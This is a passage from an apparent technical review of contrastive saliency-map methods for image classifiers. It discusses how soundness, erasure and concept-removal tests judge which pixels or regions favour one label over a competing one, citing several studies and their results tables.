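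Gupta and colleagues show two such cases from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A network correctly labeled a ship and a bird, each with a probability of at least 0.99. It assigned a probability of at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship and to "frog" for the bird. The search still found masks that raised the average probability of "cat" to about 0.18 and of "frog" to about 0.71. The masks for the correct labels reached about 0.94 for the ship and 0.90 for the bird. As in Wagner and colleagues' tests, the mask itself can create evidence for a label.

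They borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Completeness here is unrelated to Gupta and Arora's property of the same name. Let f be the probability of a label for the full picture. Let A be the label's average probability as its map's pixels appear on a grey background, from most to least important. The map is α-complete and β-sound for that label if

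A ≥ α f and A ≤ f / β

Both scores have a maximum of 1. A low α means the map fails to support a label to which the classifier gives substantial probability, and a low β means the map supports a label more strongly than the classifier does. Small thresholds keep labels with tiny probabilities from dominating the result. For each picture, the method receives its worst score over all labels, and the final result is the average of these scores over the pictures.

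One photograph had a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". A search with a weak penalty on ragged masks gave average probabilities of 0.70 for the desk and 0.29 for the computer. The result was fully complete for both labels, but its soundness for the computer was only 0.44 because 0.29 is more than twice 0.13. A stronger penalty lowered the averages to 0.65 and 0.15. This reduced completeness for the desk slightly, to 0.97, and raised soundness for the computer to 0.89.

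Gupta and colleagues explain the effect of smoothness with a linear classifier that has two labels. A scattered mask can justify either label by picking only the inputs that favour it. Suppose instead that the inputs are shuffled and the mask must be one unbroken stretch. A long enough stretch is like a random sample, so its total contribution to the score almost always has the same sign as the total for all the inputs. They prove that a length on the order of log(d)/γ² is enough, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the smallest margin by which the right label wins when each input vector is scaled to unit norm. With high probability, some stretch of this length then justifies the right label and none justifies the wrong one.

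Their own search also makes the task harder by filling the removed area with pixels from a random training picture, so the kept pixels must produce the label even when parts of another scene surround them. The search averages over ten such pictures at each of 2,000 steps.

They compared the search with earlier methods on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One of these methods was the mask-drawing network from *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020).

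| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same with a weaker smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same with a full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| The same with grey infill during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Blob in the centre of the picture | 0.64 | 0.71 |
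| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Filling the gaps with other pictures improved completeness, even though the test filled them with grey. On CIFAR-10, increasing the smoothness penalty from zero to its highest setting raised soundness from 0.17 to 0.57 and lowered completeness from 0.92 to 0.77.

The last two rows show that a map can score well while ignoring both the classifier and the label. A blob in the centre scored higher than Fong and Vedaldi's method on both measures, mainly because Imagenette's objects tend to be in the middle. When Gupta and colleagues cropped the pictures to a random corner, the blob's scores fell to 0.50 and 0.54, while their own method still scored 0.76 and 0.84. Even a random map was fairly sound, because a map that supports no label cannot support a wrong one.

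### One mask for every label

Phang and colleagues' network matched the best soundness score by what Gupta and colleagues call "cheating". In photographs with both elephants and zebras, it returned the same mask for both labels, and that mask contained both animals. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method reuse the correct label's mask for every label, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall.

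The masks are identical because Phang and colleagues never give their network a label, so that it can work when nobody knows the right answer. They train it to keep whatever supports the correct label and to leave a background that makes the classifier as uncertain as possible. A zebra left in the background would make the classifier more certain, so the mask has to cover it too. The masks from the version that Gupta and colleagues tested passed the randomised-weights test, even though that version was also trained against a changing pool of classifiers and Phang and colleagues caution that it "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier".

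The husky picture shows how soundness can reward this behaviour. An accurate map for wolf ranks the snow first, then the face, then the collar. Revealing the regions in that order gives wolf probabilities of 0.629, 0.493 and 0.267, an average of 0.46. The wolf probability for the full picture is only 0.267, so the map's soundness is 0.58. The husky map ranks the face first, then the collar, then the snow. Reusing it for wolf gives an average wolf probability of 0.21, so its soundness is a perfect 1, and its completeness is still 0.80.

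The accurate map scores low, without any artefact, because it reveals the snow before the evidence for husky, so wolf scores higher. Soundness therefore doesn't distinguish invented evidence from real evidence that is outweighed by stronger evidence. It is a useful check on labels for which the picture contains no evidence, such as cat for the ship. For a close runner-up, a mask that raises the label's probability may be what someone looking for competing evidence wants.

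Gupta and colleagues partly deal with the reused masks by also reporting completeness for the labels the classifier did not choose. Phang and colleagues' network did badly on this measure. In the husky picture, though, the reused map's score of 0.80 would look respectable.

### Networks that draw a mask for each class

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network that draws a separate mask for every class in a single pass. Its training loss has four parts:

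- The classifier should give the correct labels when it sees only the pixels in their masks.
- The classifier should be as uncertain as possible about the rest of the picture.
- Masks should be small, although those for labels in the picture must cover a minimum area.
- Masks should be smooth.

They tested the masks on VOC-2007, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. To photographs of one kind of object, they applied the mask for either that object's label or another label, then recorded the softmax probability of the object's own label. The table gives these probabilities, in per cent, averaged over nine thresholds for turning the masks into black and white.

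| Photographs of | No mask | Bottle mask | Car mask | Cat mask | Dog mask | Person mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | 20.6 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Cars | 70.5 | 6.7 | 62.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Cats | 72.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 60.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Dogs | 58.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 57.6 | 4.6 |
| People | 69.4 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 71.0 |

The right mask preserved most of the probability, and the wrong masks cut it to near 5%, which is what each label would get in an equal split among 20. For photographs of people, the right mask raised the probability slightly, probably because it hid other objects whose labels had taken part of the total.

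Other methods separated the labels less well. With RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, photographs of cats scored 49.6% under the cat mask and 41.9% under the dog mask. With a network trained using Dabkowski and Gal's objective, they scored 72.6% and 59.2%. Grad-CAM came closest to the new network, with 43.7% and 9.0%, but it kept less of the cat.

These numbers show that a dog mask removes the cat, but not whether it contains anything the classifier would identify as a dog. Even an empty mask would do well in every wrong column of the table. Testing for the dog requires the probability of "dog" under the dog mask, which is the comparison Gupta and colleagues make.

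The training also encourages empty masks, as with Dabkowski and Gal's fast network. The loss uses the true labels and penalises the area of every mask whose label is absent from the picture, so it would shrink the wolf mask for a picture of a husky towards nothing. Stalder and colleagues chose the true labels partly so that the network would learn masks for objects the classifier misses, and they assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on its training pictures. The method is therefore better suited to separating two objects in a scene than to finding evidence for a plausible but wrong label.

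The masks did reveal some context. For one photograph of a train, the train mask included the tracks, and so did the maps from the other methods. Most training photographs of trains show tracks, so the classifier had probably learned to use them.

### Negative values and annotated objects

Many of these maps discard negative values. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) keeps them in BiCAM, a method for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information from them with attention weights. BiCAM multiplies each patch's internal features by the gradient of the chosen label's logit, then weights the result by the attention that links the patch to the network's summary of the picture. It sums these values over the last eight of twelve layers. Patches with a positive total support the label, and those with a negative total count against it.

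In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reversed the signs. To test this on more images, Su and Luo compared the maps with human annotations of objects in the VOC 2012 and COCO datasets. They measured overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

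| Comparison | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive map with the object asked about | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Negative map with the other objects | 0.26 | 0.11 |

For the target objects, the best earlier method scored 0.36 and 0.28. No earlier method produced negative maps to compare with. Su and Luo take the scores as a sign that the negative regions are meaningful and not random noise. The VOC result gives this some support, but it would be easier to judge alongside scores for random maps or for a map of everything outside the target. On COCO, an overlap of 0.11 means that most of the marked area falls outside the objects or most of the objects' area is unmarked.

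Even a high overlap would not prove that the map found competing evidence. An annotator outlines every chair and person in a photograph of a dog, whether or not they affect the dog's score. The classifier may use only part of an object, or something that nobody annotated. In the husky picture, the competing evidence is snow. A collection of labelled objects has no outline for snow, so a map that marked it perfectly would have an overlap of zero. Su and Luo acknowledge that there are no true attributions to compare with and that IoU is an indirect measure.

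The overlap also depends on BiCAM's temperature setting, which flattens the attention weights used for the map without changing the classifier. On VOC, the positive map's overlap was about 0.11 at a temperature of 1, 0.37 at 2 and 0.21 at 3. Su and Luo chose 2 using the same dataset they report the result on.

A negative value means only that a small increase in the patch's features would lower one label's logit, so some competing evidence isn't negative. The snow, for example, would be positive on BiCAM's husky map, although it favours wolf. Like other maps of a single logit, BiCAM's maps also include whatever the network adds equally to every logit. Subtracting the wolf map from the husky map would solve both problems.

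### Watermarks that the network did not need

A map can change with the label and still mark regions mainly because they stand out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the label. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

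The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a clue. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer depended on the animal. The networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 in both cases.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two variants of LRP. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 with a watermark present and around 1 without one. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two versions, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at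 most 3%. A simple edge filter, which does not use the network, produced very similar-looking maps.

A useless watermark may still affect a network's output, and one could object that a map should then show it. For example, a network might detect the watermark to cancel its effect on the animal underneath. This could explain some of the importance in the second version. It may also help explain why the networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one. But the first group's accuracy depended on the watermark far more than the second group's did, and the maps barely reflected the difference.

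Clark and colleagues next reversed the number code for brightness, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The retrained networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, while deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more. In a second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, brightening a picture raised the importance of its lightness channel and darkening the picture lowered it, for every method except deconvolution. This happened whether or not brightness had been a clue to the label.

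The experiments by Clark and colleagues have limits as a guide to explaining why a classifier chose one label over another. They used one type of network with two classes and took the absolute value of every map, which discards the distinction between evidence for a cat and evidence for a dog. They did not test Grad-CAM or any contrastive method. Subtracting one label's signed map from the other's would cancel the contribution of a watermark that adds equally to both.

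Subtraction would not remove every effect of brightness, though. With gradient times input, the difference between two labels' maps is each pixel's value multiplied by the difference between the labels' gradients at that pixel. If black is 0, a black collar scores zero on both maps and on their difference, however much the network relies on it, while white snow keeps its full score. A high score for the snow is therefore not enough to show that it mattered more than the collar, even when the map changes correctly from husky to wolf.

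## Erasing the marked regions and watching both classes

Researchers test whether the regions marked on a map matter to the classifier's choice by erasing those regions, or everything else, and running the classifier again. Many of these tests track only one label's score. A test of why the classifier chose husky over wolf has to track both scores, because erasing evidence the two classes share can lower the husky score a lot while barely changing its lead over wolf.

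### Which score to read

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) runs erasure tests on language models and records the softmax probability instead of the raw logit, because erasing part of the input may shift all the logits together.

Probabilities have the opposite weakness, since a probability close to 1 can change little even when much of the evidence is removed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a prediction with two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 and the odds from about 90:1 to 16:1, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943.

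Wang and Wang compare the two most likely classes directly. For the top class, with logit z₁, and the runner-up, with logit z₂, the relative probability of the top class is

exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

and the runner-up gets the rest. This score depends only on the logit margin between the two and ignores all the other labels.

In the husky picture, wolf is the runner-up with a relative probability of 0.269. An ordinary wolf map is positive for the face and the snow, and keeping only those two regions raises wolf to 0.5, a tie with husky. The contrastive wolf map is positive only for the snow, and keeping only the snow raises wolf to 0.731. Wolf rises less with the ordinary map because that map also keeps the face, which supports husky more than wolf.

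### Birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars

In Wang and Wang's lead example, the network gave a seabird a probability of 0.731 of being a northern fulmar and 0.221 of being a black-footed albatross. They blurred the regions that a map marked as negative for albatross, which should raise the albatross probability. With ordinary Grad-CAM, it fell below 0.05 instead. With the contrastive version, it rose to 0.835, and the fulmar probability dropped to 0.002. The paper gives albatross as the bird's true label. Eriksson and colleagues list this among the paper's mistakes, but the test uses only the network's scores.

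The main experiment uses five image datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart. Wang and Wang used VGG-16 and included only images where the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. They kept the positive or the negative regions of each map and either blurred the rest or filled it with zeros or the average colour. The table shows the runner-up's average relative probability when only its positive Grad-CAM regions were kept and the rest was blurred. The last row is from Eriksson and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on the bird images with their own code.

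| Pictures | Original | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 |
| Birds, repeated | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The infill made little difference in the repeated experiment. The two maps gave 0.469 and 0.761 with zeros, and 0.468 and 0.759 with the average colour. Eriksson and colleagues also blurred the same number of pixels for both maps, so the contrastive map's better result did not come from keeping more or less of the picture.

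With the ordinary map, the runner-up's average on birds rises from 0.288 to 0.461, but damage to the pictures could cause that rise by itself. If an edit destroyed everything in the pictures, neither class would have an advantage and the runner-up's average would probably end up near 0.5. Damage alone could not explain a rise to 0.759, because the runner-up then clearly beats the class that had been ahead. Neither paper's table includes a random mask, which would show how much of the change comes from damage.

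The tables also contain fewer independent results than they seem to. The contrastive maps for the top two classes are almost opposites, so keeping the negative regions for the top class is nearly the same edit as keeping the positive regions for the runner-up. In the repeated experiment, keeping the top class's negative regions left it with 0.271 and therefore left the runner-up with 0.729, close to the 0.759 the runner-up got when its own positive regions were kept.

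Wang and Wang also tested shifting pixels instead of erasing them. They moved every pixel of an ImageNet picture slightly up or down, according to the sign of its value on a gradient map. On nine networks, using the weighted map or the one that subtracts only the strongest competitor raised the target's probability and the accuracy. Using the ordinary map or the one that subtracts the average mostly raised the target's logit, which did not help accuracy in the same way. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern.

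### What did not reproduce

Eriksson and colleagues' heat maps had much larger negative areas than Wang and Wang's. The team suspects that the two groups drew their maps differently, but Wang and Wang had not described how they drew theirs. Wang and Wang had also stated that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but in the repeated experiment, ordinary Grad-CAM showed the reverse for every picture shown in the paper.

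The test with tiny pixel changes worked only after corrections. The published equation limited the changes incorrectly, and the paper gave the largest allowed change as 0.001, but Wang and Wang told the team they had used 0.003. The paper also did not link to any code or mention that its VGG-16 included batch normalisation, which changes the results.

Eriksson and colleagues tried the method on vision transformers too. Most of the Grad-CAM maps were nonsense, with or without the contrast. A different method, which traces attention back through the layers, worked better and marked the rice and the noodles separately in a picture of food. The researchers judged these maps by eye and did not repeat the erasure test on them.

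### A test that favours one of the maps

Eriksson and colleagues mainly object that the test favors the contrastive map, because that map comes from the gradient of the probability and the test scores maps by their effect on the probability. They consider it obvious that the contrastive map would score better than one built from the logit, and call the results "very expected".

The objection is largely right, but the result is still informative. A gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, while the test blurs large parts of the picture, so the contrastive map could have failed but didn't. Scoring by probability also makes sense, because a change in one logit need not change the classifier's behaviour at all. The ordinary map does worse because it is meant for a different question, and the experiment measures how much that difference matters for pictures with two strong candidate classes.

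The erasure test cannot show that the weighted contrast is the best contrastive map, because it compared that map only with an ordinary one. A fairer comparison would be with the map that subtracts only the strongest competing class. That map explains exactly the margin that the relative probability measures, so it might do equally well or better.

Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* how far a map can go wrong when it is optimized directly for the test used to score it. They searched for the pixel order that scores best on the insertion test, which reveals pixels on a black background from most to least important and averages the label's probability along the way. On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, their maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but were scattered fragments.

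To find out where the high scores came from, they switched off channels in a late layer for each original picture, each time choosing the channel that lowered the label's probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The optimised maps kept 82% of their score, while the other methods kept between 38% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any score. The optimised maps had therefore reached the right label mostly through features that the network had not relied on for the original picture. The same kind of search could also make the network assign the requested label to an entirely black picture, for 97% of the labels on this network.

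Contrastive Grad-CAM does not search for a mask in this way, so it is much less likely to score well by exploiting the test. But Zhang and McMillan's result means that a high score on an erasure test does not by itself establish why the network chose a label. Their check is also limited, because zeroing channels can put the network into an unnatural state, and on a vision transformer a similar check did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of some ordinary methods.

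### When one class dominates

The main table included only bird pictures with a plausible runner-up class. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on the excluded pictures, where the top class averaged 0.985. Keeping its positive regions gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Keeping its negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, so some of the difference between the maps remained.

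When no single competitor stands out, the contrastive map becomes nearly the same as the ordinary one. The score adds to the problem because a probability of 0.985 can rise by at most 0.015.

### The strongest of many rivals

In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched all the alternative labels for the one whose score falls most when a region is erased, since this is not always the runner-up. They studied CLIP, a network that scores how well each of several short texts, such as "a photo of a dog", fits a picture.

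The regions came from a method that Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) designed for CLIP in *Concept Regions Matter*. It groups image patches with similar internal features into clusters, then blocks the network's attention to one cluster at a time and records how far the label's score falls. Blocking attention requires no infill. In ordinary deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet, the method beat all eight or so earlier methods it was compared with. Its area under the accuracy curve for deletion, where lower is better, was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the next best method.

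Liu and colleagues divided each picture into eight regions and took the one whose removal lowered the target's score most. Let d_R(c) be the fall in label c's score when region R disappears. Their margin is

P(R, t) = d_R(t) − max d_R(f)

where t is the target and the maximum runs over every other label f. A negative margin means that the region contributed more to some rival than to the target. Any fall that all the labels share cancels out.

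They applied this test only to regions that had already passed two easier checks. At least half of the region had to lie inside the box around the target object, and the target's score had to fall by more than the average rival's. The second check is easy to pass when there are many rivals, as in the husky example with a thousand labels, because one strong rival barely affects the average.

The experiment used 27,708 photographs from COCO, with 80 labels, and 1,943 from VOC, with 20. Liu and colleagues chose each region with one wording of the text and tested it with three others. The table gives the percentage of regions that failed for two versions of CLIP, which divide pictures into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively.

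| Rivals in the test | COCO, 16 | COCO, 32 | VOC, 16 | VOC, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other labels | 64.4 | 64.8 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Without labels for other objects in the picture | 63.2 | 63.6 | 40.9 | 39.7 |
| With the same number of labels removed at random | 64.1 | 64.5 | 41.5 | 40.2 |
| All other labels, counting only margins below −0.5 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

A dog's region might contribute to "person" because part of a person is in it. The test in the second row leaves out the labels of everything else that annotators marked in the picture. Between 97% and 98% of the failures remained. On COCO, leaving out these labels helped slightly more than leaving out random ones, and on VOC the difference was too small to be sure of. So most of the strongest competing labels were for things that were not in the picture.

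The failure rates may be inflated because the test compares the target with whichever rival's score fell most. With 79 rivals, one can easily lose slightly more than the target by chance, which may partly explain why COCO did worse than VOC. The last row of the table is less vulnerable to this. At a margin of −0.5, removing the region improves the target's odds against that rival by a factor of about 1.65, and over a third of the COCO regions failed by more than that.

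The strongest rival may also have scored too low to be chosen. If erasing a dog's face lowers the score for "bear" more than the score for "dog", the face is not specific to dogs, but this matters little to the choice if "bear" was far behind. The target label was also that of the largest annotated object, whichever label CLIP preferred. The audit is therefore a good test of whether a region is specific to one label, but a less direct test of why a label beat its closest competitor.

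Liu and colleagues next looked for better regions among the other seven. They found one that passed for only 6% to 8% of the failures on COCO, and for 27% to 31% on VOC. Most of these alternatives had much less effect on the target. When they required the target's score to fall by nearly as much as before (within 0.02), fewer than 1% of the failures had an acceptable replacement. Allowing a difference of 0.20 raised the share to about 2% on COCO and 7% on VOC.

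A better ranking of the same regions would therefore help little. The clusters may be too coarse. If a cluster combined the husky's face with the snow, it would add 3.5 to both husky and wolf, and no ranking could separate the two. But smaller regions would not solve the problem if CLIP uses the same evidence for several labels. Replacements that did pass also tended to cover less of the object. The share of the region inside the object's box fell by 14 to 28 percentage points on average, although the VOC result is based on only seven repairs.

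### Erasing concepts instead of pixels

Visser and colleagues, whose beagle and foxhound example appeared earlier, erase learned patterns inside the network. They approximate the activity in the layer before the output as a sum of ten patterns, or concepts, each with a non-negative strength. They then apply Integrated Gradients to the logit margin between a target a and a foil b, starting with every concept's strength at zero. This gives one signed number for each concept.

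An erasure test that records only the margin cannot distinguish mostly shared evidence, like the husky's face, from one-sided evidence, like the collar, because both add 1 to husky's lead over wolf. So it helps to split each number into the concept's effects on the two logits.

To check the numbers, Visser and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and tracked the margin between beagle and English foxhound. Removing concepts that favoured one breed moved the margin towards the other, and the margin reversed direction once the remaining concepts all favoured the other breed. The usual ranking, by importance to "beagle" alone, did not produce this pattern.

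Part of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. In a standard ResNet-50, only averaging and a linear layer come after the point where the concepts are extracted. The margin is then a sum over the concepts, so setting one to zero changes the margin by exactly the amount Integrated Gradients assigned to it. The objection to Wang and Wang's test applies more strongly here.

Visser and colleagues also removed the concept's direction from the network's original activity. This is a stronger test because the ten concepts only approximate that activity and their directions overlap. They tested 202 pairs of classes, removing two concepts each time. Removing concepts according to the contrastive ranking moved the margin in the expected direction more than using a random ranking or the ordinary importance ranking. The difference from ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the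 foil, which makes sense because ordinary importance has no sign and cannot identify evidence for the other class. Because the approximation loses information, they trust the order and sign of the scores more than their exact size.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects deletion tests for concepts. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and may leave the network with activity that no real picture would produce. The comparison with random concepts only partly solves this, since some removals may be more disruptive than others.

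A further experiment measured how much else changes when someone removes the concepts that separate two classes. Visser and colleagues compared the change in the margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else:

specificity = change in the margin / (change in the margin + change in the broader contrast)

A value near 1 means the removal mainly affected the choice between the two classes, and a value near 0.5 means it affected both contrasts equally. The score for a group of labels is the log-sum-exp of their logits.

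In the husky picture, husky and wolf form the group, and cat is the only class outside it. Erasing the face changes the margin by 1 and the broader contrast by 2.62, so the face's specificity is 0.28. The face affects the choice between husky and wolf, but it has a larger effect on the choice between canine and cat. The snow and the collar score about 0.6.

For beagle and foxhound, specificity was low when the broader group was still close to the two breeds, such as dogs or carnivores. It tended to rise with broader groups and with foils further from the target, and the same trend appeared across 12 target classes. Erasing the most contrastive concepts for two similar breeds therefore also removes much of what makes the picture look like a dog, so the edit doesn't isolate the evidence for one breed.

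### Maps that add up exactly

In most networks, a map only estimates how much each pixel contributed. In *Seeing Why*, Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026) built classifiers simple enough that each contribution can be calculated exactly. They run on quantum chips or, in simulation, on light passing through lenses and patterned plates. Each classifier turns a picture into a list of amplitudes, transforms them linearly and measures the share of the output that lands in each class's group of detectors. That share is the class's probability P_g. A picture with no information would give the class a fixed share b_g, about one tenth with ten classes.

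Since measured intensity is the square of an amplitude, the difference P_g − b_g is a sum of products of pairs of amplitudes. Splitting each product equally between its two pixels gives the evidence of pixel x for class g:

e_g(x) = a(x) · Σ_y M_g(x, y) a(y) / Z

Here a(x) is the pixel's amplitude, M_g is a table of numbers that the trained system determines (only the real part counts), and Z is the total light that reaches the detectors. The evidence from all the amplitudes adds up to exactly P_g − b_g. Colour pictures also have amplitudes for their average colours, which belong to no pixel, so the visible map may omit part of the total.

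These maps are contrastive by construction. The class probabilities add up to one, and so do the fixed shares, so the tables M_g add up to zero over the classes. The evidence for the ten classes therefore adds up to zero at every pixel, which means that evidence against "leopard" at a pixel is evidence for the other nine classes taken together.

Tongloy and Jomtarak tested the maps on 300 small photographs of ten kinds of object. They ranked each photograph's pixels by their evidence for the true label, replaced some of them with the photograph's average colour and classified it again. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after they replaced 5% of the pixels, or about 51 of 1,024.

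| Pixels deleted | Optical classifier | Quantum classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 56.3 |
| Most positive evidence | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Highest gradient times input | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Largest effect when deleted alone | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| Highest plain gradient | 65.0 | 52.3 |
| Random | 70.6 | 55.6 |
| Most negative evidence | 97.3 | 94.0 |

The last row is the most direct example of removing competing evidence. Deleting about 51 pixels that counted against the true label raised the optical classifier's accuracy from 73.0% to 97.3%. The random row shows that deleting pixels does not help in general.

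Two ordinary methods did equally well, so exactness did not produce these large effects. Gradient times input has to match because it is exactly twice the evidence if Z stays fixed. The test is also close to the definition of the maps. Before the system rescales the picture, deleting one pixel changes the class's total by minus twice that pixel's evidence, plus a small term that depends only on the pixel. As with the concepts, much of the agreement comes from algebra, though the effect of deleting many pixels together still had to be measured.

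The classifiers' narrow leads help explain why so few pixels mattered. Tongloy and Jomtarak measure a class's lead as the rise in its probability above its fixed share, divided by the largest rise possible. On this scale, the optical classifier's answer led the next class by only 0.016 on average. A deep network that gives its answer a probability of 0.99 would probably need a much larger change. The results come from one training run per classifier. Tongloy and Jomtarak call them exploratory because they used the test pictures to choose how to crop the photographs.

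The rise to 97.3% does not show how to correct the classifier, because the test uses the true label to choose which pixels to delete. Suppose the classifier calls a leopard a bonsai. The test deletes the pixels that count against "leopard", but someone classifying a new photograph would not know that "leopard" was the answer. Deleting the evidence against some other label might push the classifier towards that label, much as mask searches can find support for a cat in a picture of a ship.

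Tongloy and Jomtarak therefore repeated the test with the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. Deleting the most negative evidence for the predicted label never changed the prediction and only widened its lead. The image mistaken for a bonsai would still be labeled a bonsai, and accuracy would stay at 73.0%.

Deleting the most positive evidence for the classifier's own answer was more informative. When 2% of the pixels were deleted this way, the optical classifier kept 49.8% of its correct answers but only 11.1% of its wrong ones. This version doesn't require the true label, so it might help flag doubtful answers, although it doesn't show which label is right.

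## Single cases and studies with people

A few documented mistakes help show how competing evidence leads to a particular error, and experiments with people partly answer whether they can use that evidence. Averages over thousands of pictures don't address either question.

### The shark, the seal and the boat

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, studied a photograph of a great white shark that a ResNet-50 had labelled "killer whale". The picture also contained a seal and a boat. They identified the filters (small sets of weights that each detect one pattern) whose weights had an unusually strong effect on the error for this picture. They then mapped the pixels that made the top ten filters stand out, and the map highlighted both the seal and the boat. The calculation uses the correct label, so it can help explain a known mistake but cannot be used to find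 one.

When the seal was covered, the network still classified the picture as "killer whale", although with a lower probability, which suggests that the error did not come only from mistaking the seal for a killer whale. Covering all the most strongly marked areas, including the boat, changed the label to "great white shark". Covering unmarked areas, such as a person or some of the water, increased the network's confidence in the wrong label.

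Levin and colleagues then pasted the seal and the boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, all of which the network had labelled correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

The pasting test is stronger evidence than the heat map, which is only a prediction, or the covering test, which used the same photograph and may have added evidence of its own. Pasting tests the region in new pictures, with different sharks and different water. If pasting were equally likely to raise or lower the probability, 39 or more rises out of 40 would happen about once in 27 billion tries.

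But equal chances may be the wrong comparison. The network had labelled these sharks correctly, so "killer whale" probably started with a low probability and had more room to rise than to fall. Almost any patch that disturbed the picture might have raised it. Levin and colleagues could have tested this by pasting in the person or the water from the original photograph, but they report no such control. They also do not say whether any of the 40 labels changed.

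They suggest that the network associates killer whales with a combination of sea animals and man-made structures, since killer whales in ImageNet often appear near structures that resemble the boat. The tests do not establish that the combination matters. The seal and the boat could each add a fixed amount to the killer whale's lead, and either one could be enough to keep it ahead. Covering the boat alone and pasting the two objects separately would help distinguish these explanations.

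Levin and colleagues ran a larger experiment that did include a control. They trained another ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training pictures and collected the pictures it misclassified in the other half. In these, they covered the most strongly marked pixels outside the box around the labelled object. On average, the correct label's probability rose and the wrong label's fell. Covering the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect.

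An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "killer whale" would have been less helpful in the shark case, because it highlighted the shark and much less of the boat and the sky.

### Hiding parts of a picture by hand

For *Interaction as Explanation*, Yun (2024) built a web page where users paint over parts of a picture and see how the network's top label and confidence change. Yun tried it on five photographs with a ResNet-50. Hiding everything except a coffee mug raised the confidence in "coffee mug" to 0.74, so the background had been lowering it, as the snow did in the husky picture. Hiding the handle as well changed the label to "pill bottle", with a confidence of 0.44.

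Backgrounds can also help a network identify the correct class. Hiding everything around a golden retriever lowered the confidence in the correct label to 0.49. When only the dog's face was visible, the network labelled the image "Labrador retriever" with a confidence of 0.83, so most of the evidence that favoured "golden retriever" must have been outside the face.

As with the truck's bumper, the top label's score does not show which labels lost probability when the mug's background was hidden. Yun chose the regions to hide and did not run a user study, so these examples show what the tool can do but not whether it helps people understand a classifier.

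### Swapping regions between pictures

Mistakes can also come from missing evidence. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) show a red-winged blackbird that their network labelled "bronzed cowbird", probably because the red spot on its wing was not clearly visible. Erasing parts of the photograph could not reveal this, because there was hardly any red to erase. Their method revealed it by copying in the red spot from a photograph of another red-winged blackbird, which raised the correct label's score.

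The method needs a second picture that the network assigns to the competing class. Before its final layers, the network represents each bird picture as a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If f(I) is the grid for the original picture I and f(I′) the grid for the second, the edited grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

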